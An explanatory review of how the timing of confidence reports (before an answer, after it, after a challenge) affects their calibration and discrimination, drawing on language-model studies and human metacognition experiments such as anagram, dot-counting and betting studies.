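# Asking for confidence before an answer, after it, and after a challenge

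## Three moments to ask for confidence, and how to score the reports

A confidence judgement is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Psychologists have long collected these judgements from people, and researchers now also collect them from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If stated confidence tracks accuracy, a low number from either is a reason to check the answer or pass the question to someone else.

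Before a pupil starts working on a problem, her teacher can ask whether she expects to solve it. The teacher can instead ask whether her solution is right after she writes it down, or whether she still thinks so after a classmate disagrees. *Pre-answer confidence* is a stated probability of being right, given after seeing the question and before producing an answer. *Post-answer confidence* is a stated probability that a particular answer, already given, is right. *Post-challenge confidence* is confidence in that original answer after disagreement, advice or pushback.

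Answering a question can change confidence for good or bad reasons. Working through the problem gives evidence about the answer by showing whether the steps fit together. But people also tend to trust an option more because they chose it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias, and a language model might do something similar. Telling which of these caused a rise in confidence requires a record of which answers were right and a way to score the confidence reports against it.

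### What each report estimates

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write pre-answer and post-answer confidence as two conditional probabilities. In words:

P(correct | question)

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

The upright bar means "given". Before answering, a model can use only the question. Afterwards it can also use its answer and its working. For many current models, that working is a long reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its final answer.

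The two probabilities also refer to slightly different events. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. P(correct | question) averages over all possible runs, while P(correct | question, reasoning, answer) concerns the one run that happened. Suppose a model solves a certain question nine times in ten and reports 0.9 beforehand. The report matches its success rate exactly, but if each attempt is scored as right (1) or wrong (0), the report is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the other time. A researcher who compares early reports with success rates and late reports with single answers therefore gives the early reports an advantage. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, avoids this by checking both reports against the correctness of the same answer.

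Papers use different names for these reports. Kale calls the early report a "feeling of knowing" and the late one a "judgement of learning", borrowing both terms from research on human memory. Finlay and colleagues call them "pre-confidence" and "post-confidence".

Post-challenge confidence is also conditioned on the challenge. How far it should move depends on how much evidence the challenge provides. A colleague who has found an arithmetic error provides some, while someone who asks "are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, provides none. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured the probability that models gave to their own answer being true over the course of a dialogue. This probability barely moved when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer.

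### What an ideal forecaster gains by answering

A common yardstick for a probability report is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the report on answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when r equals p, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

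Now give the forecaster more to go on. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that extra information cannot worsen an ideal forecaster's expected score under a proper scoring rule. "Ideal" means that the reports are the true conditional probabilities given whatever the forecaster has seen. For the Brier score the size of the gain has a simple form:

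expected Brier before − expected Brier after = average of (late report − early report)²

The gain is never negative because a square is never negative. It is zero only when the reasoning and the answer never change the ideal report, which happens when they add no information about correctness beyond what the question already gave. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states the same result in terms of two forecasters. If they have the same prior beliefs, the one with more information expects the better score.

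Ideal revisions also leave average confidence unchanged, because some answers look better than expected and others look worse. So if a respondent's average confidence rises after answering, for the same questions and answers, by more than chance would explain, at least one of the two sets of reports is miscalibrated.

Real respondents are not ideal, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will improve. However, a respondent who gives a number before answering could repeat it afterwards and keep the same Brier score. If the score gets worse, the respondent used the new information in a way that was worse than ignoring it.

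A model's confidence estimates can become less accurate after it answers. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave two models 400 logic puzzles. Each model first estimated its chance of success after being told not to solve the puzzle. It then solved the puzzle with written reasoning, saw the question with its own answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brier score worsened from 0.316 before answering to 0.456 after, well outside the margins of error (0.029 and 0.041). Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a respondent would get by saying 50% every time.

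Kale ran the models at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness, so the question more or less fixes the answer in advance. A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from the question alone and would learn nothing by watching the model write it. To apply the theorem to a real respondent, we therefore have to count the results of thinking it has not done yet as "information".

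### Calibration and discrimination

A low Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but confidence reports can be good on one and poor on the other. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level.

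The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the reports into bins, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by the number of reports in it:

ECE = Σ (share of reports in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

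A forecaster can do very well on ECE even if its reports are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 70% of its answers right and reports 70% confidence on every one, all the reports fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives the Brier score of such a constant forecast as q(1 − q), where q is the share of right answers, which is 0.21 here.

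Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, using a simplified version of an earlier method, to state its confidence before reasoning, and tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems. Its ECE was 0.023, among the best of the seven versions they compared, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished the problems it got right from those it got wrong. The model answered 82.8% of the problems correctly, and its Brier score was 0.143, compared with 0.142 for a constant forecast of 82.8%.

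*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) identifies a second weakness of ECE, that the result depends on how the researcher draws the bins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested a confidence signal from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. On the same 842 questions, the signal's ECE was 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. A difference in ECE of 0.01 or 0.02 between early and late reports could therefore come from the choice of bins.

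AUROC needs no bins, but it depends only on the order of the reports. A model that raises every report by the same amount keeps its AUROC, even if the reports no longer match its accuracy. Middling values are also less useful than they seem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, and simulates a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that withholds its least confident answers. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28%.

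The Brier score is sensitive to both virtues. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes out the split. Group the answers by the confidence they received. The Brier score is then the sum of two terms:

- a calibration term, the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its accuracy a
- a refinement term, the average of a(1 − a), which shrinks as the groups' accuracies move towards 0 or 1

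A forecaster has good refinement when it sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, whatever confidence level it assigns to each group.

### A worked example

For example, a model might answer each easy question in a large set correctly 90% of the time and each hard question 50% of the time. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, it gets 70% right overall. Before answering, the ideal reports are 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones. These reports have an ECE of 0 because confidence matches accuracy in each group. The Brier score is ½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17, and the AUROC is 0.74.

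Then the model answers. Answering the easy questions provides no new evidence about which answers are right. On the hard ones, the working goes well for half of the answers, which are right 80% of the time, and badly for the other half, which are right 20% of the time. Ideal reports are now 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The Brier score falls from 0.17 to 0.125, AUROC rises to 0.83, and ECE stays at 0. The 0.045 fall in the Brier score matches the formula for the gain, since the report moved by 0.3 on half of the questions and ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. The average report stays at 0.7.

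The final case adds some attachment. The model uses all the information gained from answering, but adds 0.15 to every report, with a cap at 1. The reports become 1, 0.95 and 0.35.

| Reports | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.7 on everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ideal, before answering: 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Ideal, after answering: 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.83 |
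| After answering, plus 0.15: 1, 0.95, 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.83 |

AUROC is unchanged because the order of the reports is the same. ECE has risen from 0 to 0.125. The Brier score has risen to 0.141, entirely because its calibration term has risen from 0 to 0.016, while refinement stays at 0.125.

The inflated late report in the last row scores better than the ideal pre-answer reports on Brier and AUROC but worse on ECE. A researcher who measured only ECE would conclude that answering makes confidence reports worse, while one who measured only AUROC would conclude that it makes them better. The late report contains more information about the answer, but also an error that the early report did not have. A better Brier score after answering therefore doesn't rule out attachment to the answer, since here the gain from information (0.045) was larger than the loss from inflation (0.016).

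If 0.2 had been added instead of 0.15, AUROC would have dropped to 0.80, because the reports of 0.9 and 0.8 would both have become 1 under the cap. Language models often report confidence near the top of the scale, so inflation in practice can harm discrimination as well as calibration.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

An experiment on timing should change the moment of the request and nothing else. That is harder than it sounds.

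Confidence reports should be compared on the same questions, because the Brier score depends on how many answers are right. A constant forecast equal to the accuracy shows no skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet it scores 0.21 when accuracy is 70% and about 0.05 when it is 95%. Even small differences in which questions are covered can mislead. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, their internal probe, and agreement among ten sampled answers. When they scored each method on all the questions it covered, the three had nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043. On the 842 questions that all three covered, stated confidence had the best ECE (0.033, against 0.068 for agreement) but the worst Brier score (0.171, against 0.147). Its ECE was low because the stated values clustered near the overall accuracy of 28%, much like a constant forecast.

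It also matters whether the two requests share a conversation. Finlay and colleagues have the model write its early report, reasoning, answer and late report in one continuous response, so the early report can influence the late one. Kale uses separate prompts, and the prompt for rating the answer doesn't include the earlier number. Context can also change a report even when the model is rating the same thing. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked for a model's confidence in identical unfinished reasoning traces under different contexts. Average confidence was lower in the plain baseline context than in the others.

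An experimenter who asks for confidence in a separate conversation must also decide whether to show the model its answer. If the model sees only the question, its report is effectively a pre-answer one, even if it answered the same question earlier in another conversation. Most designs therefore include the answer. For example, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collects the answer and then asks for a rating of it in a separate step.

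When researchers paste the answer in, the model's confidence can depend on whose answer it appears to be. Chat models receive text divided into turns, some marked as the user's and some as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models the same answers to the same multiple-choice questions and changed only which turn contained the answer. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how they asked for it. Two studies can therefore report different post-answer confidence because one puts the answer in the user's turn and the other puts it in the model's, even if timing has the same effect in both.

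Reasoning is the hardest of these to control. If a model may think at length before it gives its "pre-answer" report, it can solve the problem first, which makes the report a measure of post-answer confidence. Kale's prompt includes the instruction "Do not solve it at all", but a model may not follow it. The amount of reasoning may also affect confidence directly, though the evidence conflicts. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how confident experts are in climate statements. The model overshot by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens (word fragments). *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models became better calibrated as they reasoned, although forcing them to continue longer did not necessarily help further. The tasks differ enough that both may be right. An experiment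 that allows more reasoning at one moment than at the other changes both the timing of the report and the amount of reasoning before it.

Wording belongs on the list too, since the two requests can't be identical ("will you" has to become "did you"). Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as one of five verbal labels, and the two reports barely correlated (0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank). Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, since *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found their reports more stable across rewordings of the request. It is safest to keep the scale identical and change only the tense.

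### The first comparison in language models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to compare "do I know this?" with "is this answer true?" for language models. The Anthropic researchers used models of up to 52 billion parameters that had been trained to continue text, mostly without the further training that produces a chat assistant.

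To measure the model's confidence in a proposed answer, the researchers used what they called P(True). The model first wrote an answer. A new prompt then showed it the question and the proposed answer and gave it two options, true and false. P(True) was the probability that the model gave to "true". It was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with twenty. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped.

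To measure confidence before an answer, they used P(IK), the probability that "I know", estimated from the question alone. They tried asking the model in words but saw no major gain in early experiments, so they trained an extra output on the model instead. For each training question they sampled 30 answers, and the output learned to predict the share that were right. On trivia questions it reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. When trained on trivia alone, it generalized poorly to predicting whether the model would correctly fill in the missing word of a story, with an AUROC of 0.606. Training on that task and others raised this to 0.853.

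P(IK) changed with the context, as a conditional probability should. It was 18% for an obscure question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the question followed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

They also tested whether P(IK) measured the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They compared two models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions only A could answer and 0.408 on questions only B could answer. Model B's was 0.477 on questions only B could answer and 0.409 on questions only A could answer. These gaps of five to seven points show some self-knowledge, but not much.

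*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this work with helping to establish calibration as the usual frame for a model's self-knowledge. But the work doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because P(IK) and P(True) differed in other ways too. P(IK) came from special training and P(True) from a prompt. The AUROC for P(IK) counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 sampled answers were right, whereas P(True) concerned one particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that their models had no explicit way to tell text they had written from text that someone else had supplied, so P(True) did not rely on a label marking the answer as the model's own.

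## People rating their confidence before and after they answer

Kadavath and colleagues used different methods to get their early and late confidence scores. Psychologists have made cleaner comparisons with people, using the same task and rating scale both times. They call ratings made before the response *prospective* and those made after it *retrospective*.

Memory researchers study two well-known prospective judgements, but this work doesn't settle how the timing of a confidence rating affects its accuracy. A *judgement of learning* is a person's prediction that she will later recall something she has just studied. A *feeling of knowing* is her sense, when she can't recall an answer, that she would recognize it. Kale uses "judgement of learning" differently from psychologists, for a language model's report after it has answered. Researchers often collect both judgements after the person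 has tried to recall the item and knows how the attempt went. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, knew of no earlier study that had directly compared the accuracy of ratings made immediately before and immediately after the same response.

### Anagrams, with the rating in three places

Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń gave 97 volunteers 20 seconds to work on each of 30 anagrams of Polish nouns. A word then appeared for about a third of a second, and the participant said whether it was the solution. Half the time it was. Otherwise it was a near miss, as if someone working on the letters of TOASTER saw SENATOR. Participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident". The researchers assigned them at random to one of three orders:

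- answer first: see the word, answer, rate
- word first: see the word, rate, answer
- rating first: rate, see the word, answer

Both orders that ask for confidence before the answer have a weakness. People who see the word before rating may silently decide on their answer first, in which case their rating comes after the decision. People who rate before seeing the word can't do that, but they have less information than the answer-first group.

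The researchers then estimated how strongly confidence predicted accuracy, using a mixed logistic regression:

log(odds of being right) = a + b × rating + participant's own level

The rating runs from 0 for "guessing" to 3 for "very confident", and a and b take separate values for each order. A larger b means that accuracy rises more with each step up the scale. The coefficient b measures discrimination, not calibration, because labels such as "quite confident" don't correspond to any percentage. The researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than 60% right and one who never varied her rating, leaving 86 people and 2,368 answers. The percentages below are for a typical participant and are calculated from the fitted coefficients.

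| Order | b | Right when "guessing" | Right when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 0.63 | 53% | 88% |
| Word first | 0.40 | 65% | 86% |
| Rating first | 0.29 | 65% | 82% |

Confidence predicted accuracy in every group, but predicted it best when people gave their rating after answering. Most of the difference is at the bottom of the scale. People who said after answering that they had guessed were near chance, while people who said beforehand that they would be guessing were right about two times in three. Siedlecka and colleagues suggest that people rate more cautiously before they have committed to an answer. The group that rated first also gave high ratings less often than the other two groups.

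The difference between the answer-first and rating-first groups is fairly clear (p = 0.003), but those groups had not seen the same things. The word-first group had seen everything the answer-first group had, so comparing those two is a better test of the effect of answering itself. That difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). Both tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09 for the second comparison. The regression also allowed for differences between people in overall accuracy but not in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy, which tends to make p-values too small.

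The same laboratory repeated the comparison with word lists in *Responses improve the accuracy of confidence judgements in memory tasks* (Siedlecka, Skóra and colleagues, 2018). In the first experiment, 38 people chose which of two words had been on a list they had studied. One group rated their confidence after choosing, and the other rated it before, having seen only the first letter that the two words shared. In the second experiment, all 55 people saw a single test word first, and only the order of response and rating differed. Ratings predicted accuracy better after the response in both experiments, but the effect was smaller in the second (one-sided p = 0.029). So some of the larger gap in the first experiment probably came from seeing the words, not from responding to them.

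### A rating before the question appears

In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) asked for the early rating even earlier, before participants saw the problem. Two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds, and participants chose the one with more dots. The researchers first adjusted the difference in dots until each person got about 71% right, then held it constant for 200 trials. Participants rated their confidence after every choice, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Before every fifth trial, they also rated their chance of getting the coming choice right. They received no feedback. In case people anchored on their first number, the researchers left out the late rating on every trial that also had an early one, which left 160 late and 40 early ratings per person.

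The payment scheme rewarded honest ratings. For each rating the computer drew a random number from 1 to 100. If the rating was higher than the number, the participant won a point for a right choice and lost one for a wrong choice. If it was lower, she played a lottery in which the number drawn was her percentage chance of winning. For a rating p and a true chance s of being right, the expected payoff is

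2ps − p² = s² − (p − s)²

Her penalty is therefore the squared difference between her rating and the truth, as in the Brier score, so she does best by reporting p = s.

The results cover 39 of the 47 participants, who got about 67% right whether or not they had made a prediction first. Discrimination between right and wrong choices was much better after the choice than before it. The AUROC beforehand was not significantly different from 0.5, so the predictions did not reliably indicate which choices would be right. Calibration was also better afterwards (p = 0.017). Participants were overconfident both before and after choosing, and the amount of overconfidence did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Those who were more overconfident beforehand tended to be more overconfident afterwards (a correlation of 0.43).

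The chance-level AUROC is only weak evidence that people rated their early confidence badly, because every trial was equally hard. The best they could do before answering was to report their own success rate every time, and a constant report always has an AUROC of 0.5. The researchers excluded four people because their early ratings barely varied, although giving nearly constant ratings was close to the best strategy.

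The calibration result also needs caution, since part of the apparent disadvantage of early ratings could come from there being fewer of them. The calibration score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each rating level, averaged over ratings, and chance variation inflates it when there are few ratings. A perfectly calibrated person who used all six levels would, by chance alone, score about 0.024 on average with 40 ratings but only 0.006 with 160.

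The dot study and the anagram study therefore measure different gaps. Participants in the anagram study worked on the anagram before giving any rating, and the word-first group had also seen the proposed solution. The gap between that group and the answer-first group estimates what responding adds for someone who has already seen the whole problem. In the dot study, participants gave the early rating before seeing the item, so the gap also includes everything they learned by looking at it. Only the anagram study's early ratings measure pre-answer confidence in the strict sense, and its gap is smaller and less certain.

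### Single trials and runs of five

A third study used a design close to the dot study's and had similar results on discrimination, but not on overconfidence. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, showed people six striped patches for a fifth of a second and asked whether one of them had higher contrast. To test whether people might be poor at predicting single trials but better at predicting runs of trials, they had participants rate both single trials ("local" ratings) and blocks of five ("global" ratings), before and after. Each participant completed 600 trials over two days, without feedback, and 26 people remained in the analysis. As in the dot study, participants gave the early ratings before seeing the stimulus.

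Otomo and Kawachi separated two ways confidence can be related to accuracy. A person may be more accurate on the trials where she is more confident, or confident people may be more accurate than less confident people. The odds ratios below measure the first. They show how much the odds of a right answer rose when a person's confidence was one standard deviation higher, with 1 meaning no relationship.

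| Rating | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before, next trial | 1.08 | 0.97–1.19 |
| Before, next five trials | 1.04 | 0.93–1.15 |
| After, last trial | 1.82 | 1.68–1.96 |
| After, last five trials | 1.28 | 1.19–1.38 |

Early ratings were still a poor guide to when people would succeed, even when each rating covered five trials instead of one. But people with higher average confidence were more accurate in all four conditions, including the two early ones, so people did have some idea of how good they were at the task.

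When an analysis pools everyone's ratings, people's knowledge of how good they are at the task can look like knowledge of which trials they will get right. Otomo and Kawachi found a positive link between early confidence and accuracy in their pooled analysis, but they warn against taking it as evidence that people can pick out the good trials in advance. The regression in Siedlecka and colleagues' anagram study doesn't separate the two kinds of knowledge either. Some of the link between accuracy and confidence rated before the answer may mean only that good anagram solvers knew they were good.

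The two perceptual studies found opposite biases in average confidence. Fleming and colleagues' participants were overconfident throughout, while Otomo and Kawachi's were underconfident in all four conditions, by nearly five percentage points more before the task than after it. The rating scales may explain part of this difference. Fleming and colleagues' scale started at 50%, which is chance for a two-way choice. Otomo and Kawachi's ran from 0% to 100%, so a participant who felt unsure could choose 20% or 40% even though blind guessing would do better. Together, the studies don't support a general rule that people are more overconfident before answering than after, or the reverse.

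*Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people heard a seven-tone sequence, made an early judgement, then heard a second sequence and said whether the two matched. For the early judgement, half of the 204 people analysed rated their memory of the first sequence, and the other half chose between a safe bet and a risky one. Average confidence after answering was higher in easy trials than in hard ones, but average early judgements were the same in both. Difficulty depended on how similar the two sequences were, which people couldn't tell from the first one alone, although they could have learned what to expect because they got feedback and stayed at each difficulty level for 36 trials. Bets predicted accuracy better than memory ratings did, after adjustment for performance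 on the task. So when early ratings predict accuracy poorly, the way the researcher asked for them may be part of the reason.

### Evidence that keeps accumulating

One explanation for why ratings improve after an answer is that people keep processing the evidence after they choose. Pleskac and Busemeyer (2007) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence*. Their example is a listener who hears noise through headphones and must say whether it contains a faint tone.

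1. The listener keeps a running total of evidence, L, which starts at zero if she has no leaning either way. In each short interval h she adds a noisy sample. Its average is δh if the tone is present and −δh if it is absent, and its variance is σ²h.
2. When L reaches an upper threshold θ she answers "yes". If it reaches −θ first, she answers "no".
3. She goes on adding samples for a further time τ. Pleskac and Busemeyer set this to 0.7 seconds, because people in earlier experiments typically took between half a second and a second to pick a rating after choosing.
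4. She compares the new total with a set of cut-offs and reports the confidence level it falls into.

Step 3 separates this model from the older one-stage model. People are more confident in some "yes" answers than in others, but if she stopped at the threshold, every "yes" would be based on the same total, θ, and she would be equally confident in all of them.

The later samples tend to support the truth, whichever answer she gave. By the time of the rating, average support for the chosen answer is θ + δτ if the answer is right and θ − δτ if it is wrong. Both have a standard deviation of σ√τ, so for questions of equal difficulty the discrimination of the rating is

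AUROC = Φ(δ√(2τ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose δ is 0.5 per second, σ is 1 and θ is 1. The listener gets 73% of her choices right. A rating at the moment of choice has an AUROC of 0.5. After 0.7 seconds it is 0.72, and after 1.4 seconds 0.80.

Experiments support the idea that information after a choice affects confidence. Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015), in *Post choice information integration*, changed what people could see after they had chosen, and this changed how well their confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. But people don't always need new information from outside to reassess a choice. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe an experiment in which people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards a target. The dots vanished as soon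 as the hand moved, yet people sometimes changed course on the way, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. They must have still been processing evidence they had already taken in.

*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025) compared models with and without the extra stage on data from 15 patients who judged the direction of motion. The model with the extra stage fit better for 13 of them. Patients whose confidence was read out longer after the choice in the model also had higher AUROCs, which is consistent with the formula, but this is only a correlation across a few people.

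The two-stage model leaves out any estimate of how clearly the person saw the stimulus. Newer versions in *dynConfiR* (2026), a software package for fitting such models, add this as a parallel estimate. The two-stage model also doesn't cover ratings made before the choice, so it explains why late ratings are good but not what early ones consist of. It treats the later samples as unbiased, although people may give more weight to evidence that favours the option they chose.

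### The response as a cue

Answering a question may give people cues about their accuracy that they didn't have beforehand. A person who answers quickly can take her speed as a sign that the question was easy, and one who feels her finger hit the wrong key knows she has made a mistake.

Speed is the best documented of these. In the dot study, faster choices went with higher confidence ratings given afterward. In Siedlecka and colleagues' first word-list experiment, people who answered before rating were more confident after fast responses, but there was no significant link between speed and confidence among those who rated first. In the second experiment, everyone saw the test word before rating, and the link appeared whether people rated before or after answering, presumably because they could already tell how easily the word had come back to them.

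Quick choices might come with high confidence only because strong evidence produces both. But the same authors cite work in which Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen held the strength of the stimulus constant and found that longer decisions still lowered confidence.

Separating choosing from physically responding is harder. *Confidence in action* (Siedlecka, Koculak and Paulewicz, 2021) did this by letting inaction count as an answer. In one block, 54 volunteers pressed a key if they saw more dots on the left and did nothing if they saw more on the right. In the other block, the rule was reversed. After each decision, they rated their confidence or reported an error. Confidence predicted accuracy somewhat better after a keypress, with a slope of 0.58, compared with 0.47 after inaction. The difference was larger for error reports, which were correct 84% of the time after a keypress and 56% of the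 time after inaction, but these reports followed fewer than 3% of decisions. Participants' own decisions also determined whether they pressed, so people who felt unsure may have pressed less often.

Filevich, Koß and Faivre (2020), in *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance*, removed that problem and found no benefit. Their 23 participants judged which of two alternating patterns had been on screen longer. On a random half of the trials, the computer skipped the question and went straight to the confidence rating. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that confidence would track accuracy better after an overt response, but it didn't. On the skipped trials, however, they had to infer each person's silent choice from the keys held while watching, a method that matched people's real choices only about 70% of the time. They scored metacognitive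 efficiency on a scale where 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the choice. The plausible range for the difference between conditions ran from −1.42 to 0.89, so the study can't rule out a sizeable effect.

Both studies found that action raised confidence. In the 2021 experiment, a keypress was associated with a rise of 0.08 on the four-point scale, for right and wrong decisions alike. In Filevich and colleagues' experiment, holding keys to track the patterns raised confidence slightly without making the final judgement more accurate. Responding can therefore raise confidence slightly for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

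### What people use beforehand

Without an answer to inspect, people fall back on how they have been doing. Fleming and colleagues tested this with a simple learning rule:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (latest rating − old prediction)

The "latest rating" is the confidence the person reported after her last choice, and α sets how fast predictions move. The best-fitting α averaged 0.23, so the last five ratings determine about 73% of the next prediction. Averaging over all the ratings would have been more sensible, because the task's difficulty never changed. A version of the rule that used whether each choice was right, instead of the person's confidence in it, fitted less well.

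So before answering, participants relied mainly on how well they felt they had done in the past, which makes sense because nobody told them their results. This may also explain why overconfidence was similar before and after answering, since predictions based on inflated ratings would be inflated too. Otomo and Kawachi also found that people's predictions depended on their recent confidence. They found no sign that either a person's recent confidence or her recent accuracy predicted how well she would do next.

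In these tasks, each trial looks much like the last. When items differ and people can see them first, as with the anagrams, people have further cues, such as how familiar an item seems or how easily a solution comes to mind. A feeling of knowing draws on these cues. Fleming and colleagues note that feeling-of-knowing judgements can be reliable for single items, even though their own participants' predictions were not.

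## How making a choice changes people's confidence in it

A keypress can raise confidence slightly without making it more accurate. Much earlier, psychologists looked for larger effects in people who had just made a commitment with something at stake, such as a bet.

### Before and after a bet

Knox and Inkster (1968) asked racetrack bettors to rate the chance that their horse would win, some just before they placed a bet and others just after. Those who had just bet were more optimistic than those who were about to, as Brownstein (2003) recounts in *The effects of coherence-based reasoning on betting decisions*.

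The study tested cognitive dissonance theory, Leon Festinger's idea that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they have done. A bettor who has placed her bet knows that the other horses had points in their favour too, and she can ease the discomfort by thinking better of her own horse. Before the bet she has nothing to defend, so Festinger expected no systematic bias. The theory therefore predicts that her confidence will jump when she places the bet.

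Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) repeated the comparison in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, interviewing visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition just before or just after they agreed to play a game of chance. The results strongly supported Knox and Inkster's reasoning. They also make it less likely that racetrack bettors became more confident because they learned something useful while waiting at the window, such as a late change in the odds, since a game of chance offers little to learn.

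Both studies compared different people before and after the choice, so selection could account for the difference. Some people who are about to bet may decide not to. Suppose one in five people approaching the window rates her confidence in her horse at 2 and walks away, while the rest rate theirs at 5 and bet. The average is 4.4 before the bet and 5 after it, although nobody's confidence has changed.

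### Ratings can spread apart with no change of mind

Jack Brehm's free-choice method (1956) avoids this problem by having each person give ratings twice. In his experiment, 225 women rated household appliances, chose one of two as a gift, and then rated the appliances again. Ratings of the chosen appliance went up and ratings of the rejected one went down, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The women rated how much they liked the appliances, not how likely they were to be right, but both kinds of rating raise the question of whether the choice caused the change.

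In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that a choice also reveals what the person already preferred. For example, suppose everyone first rates a kettle and a toaster at 5 out of 10. These ratings are imprecise. Half of the people really like the kettle at 6 and the toaster at 4, and the other half the reverse. Each person picks the item she really prefers three times in four, and her second ratings are accurate on average. The average second ratings are then

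chosen item: 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5

rejected item: 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.5

The two items had equal ratings at first and now differ by a full point, although nobody's liking for either has changed. The choice and the second ratings both reflected an existing preference that the first ratings did not show.

One remedy is to have people rate the options twice and then choose. If slips in choosing are unrelated to slips in rating, the example again gives 5.5 and 4.5, even though people gave both ratings before they chose. Chen and Risen found that real ratings also spread apart when people chose last, so the choice could not have caused that spread. An experimenter can estimate the effect of choosing by subtracting this spread from the spread in Brehm's order.

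Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that ratings will spread without any change in preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong as it stands, although the result holds in a narrower case. This undermines the claim that ratings must spread, but the warning that they can still stands, because one example is enough to support it.

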